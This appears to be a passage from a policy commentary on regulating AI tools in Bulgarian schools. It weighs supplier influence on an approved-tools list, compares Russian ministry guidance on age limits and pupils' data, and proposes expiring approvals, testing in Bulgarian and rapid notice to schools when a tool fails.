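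Supplier influence is a problem either way. If heads choose tools freely, companies can win them over one at a time with free trials. A list leaves companies only one decision to influence, and it is worth far more. The software industry is already close to the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science. Eleven experts from BASSCOM's community were in the working group for the readiness study the ministry commissioned. Companies can offer useful advice, but they shouldn't help decide whether their own or their competitors' products get on the list.

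Russia uses general rules instead of a product list. In September 2026 its education ministry recommended that schools prioritise state systems and services built on Russian models. According to Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, pupils in grades 1 to 4 should not use AI on their own, and those in grades 5 to 9 may use it under a teacher's supervision. Teachers may not upload personal data, marks or children's work to these services.

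These rules are easy for teachers to remember and stay useful when products change. But the same Russian guidance allows teachers to use AI to analyse pupils' results, which is difficult if they can't enter marks. The preference for Russian models also has no obvious connection to safety, and a Bulgarian list could favour local companies in the same way.

Bulgaria would do best to combine the two approaches. The ministry could set short rules on age and data for every tool and require approval only for tools that give pupils accounts or process their data. Teachers could still choose their own software for making worksheets, as long as they entered no information about pupils.

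For each approved tool, the list should include the permitted task, the minimum age and the date of the last check. Approval should expire after a year, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or its data terms. Reviewers should test the tool in Bulgarian with questions that children might ask, including a message from a child in distress, and publish the results. They should also declare any links to suppliers. When a tool fails, the ministry needs a way to tell every school the same day and offer an alternative. Otherwise, teachers will keep using the failed tool because next week's lessons depend on it.
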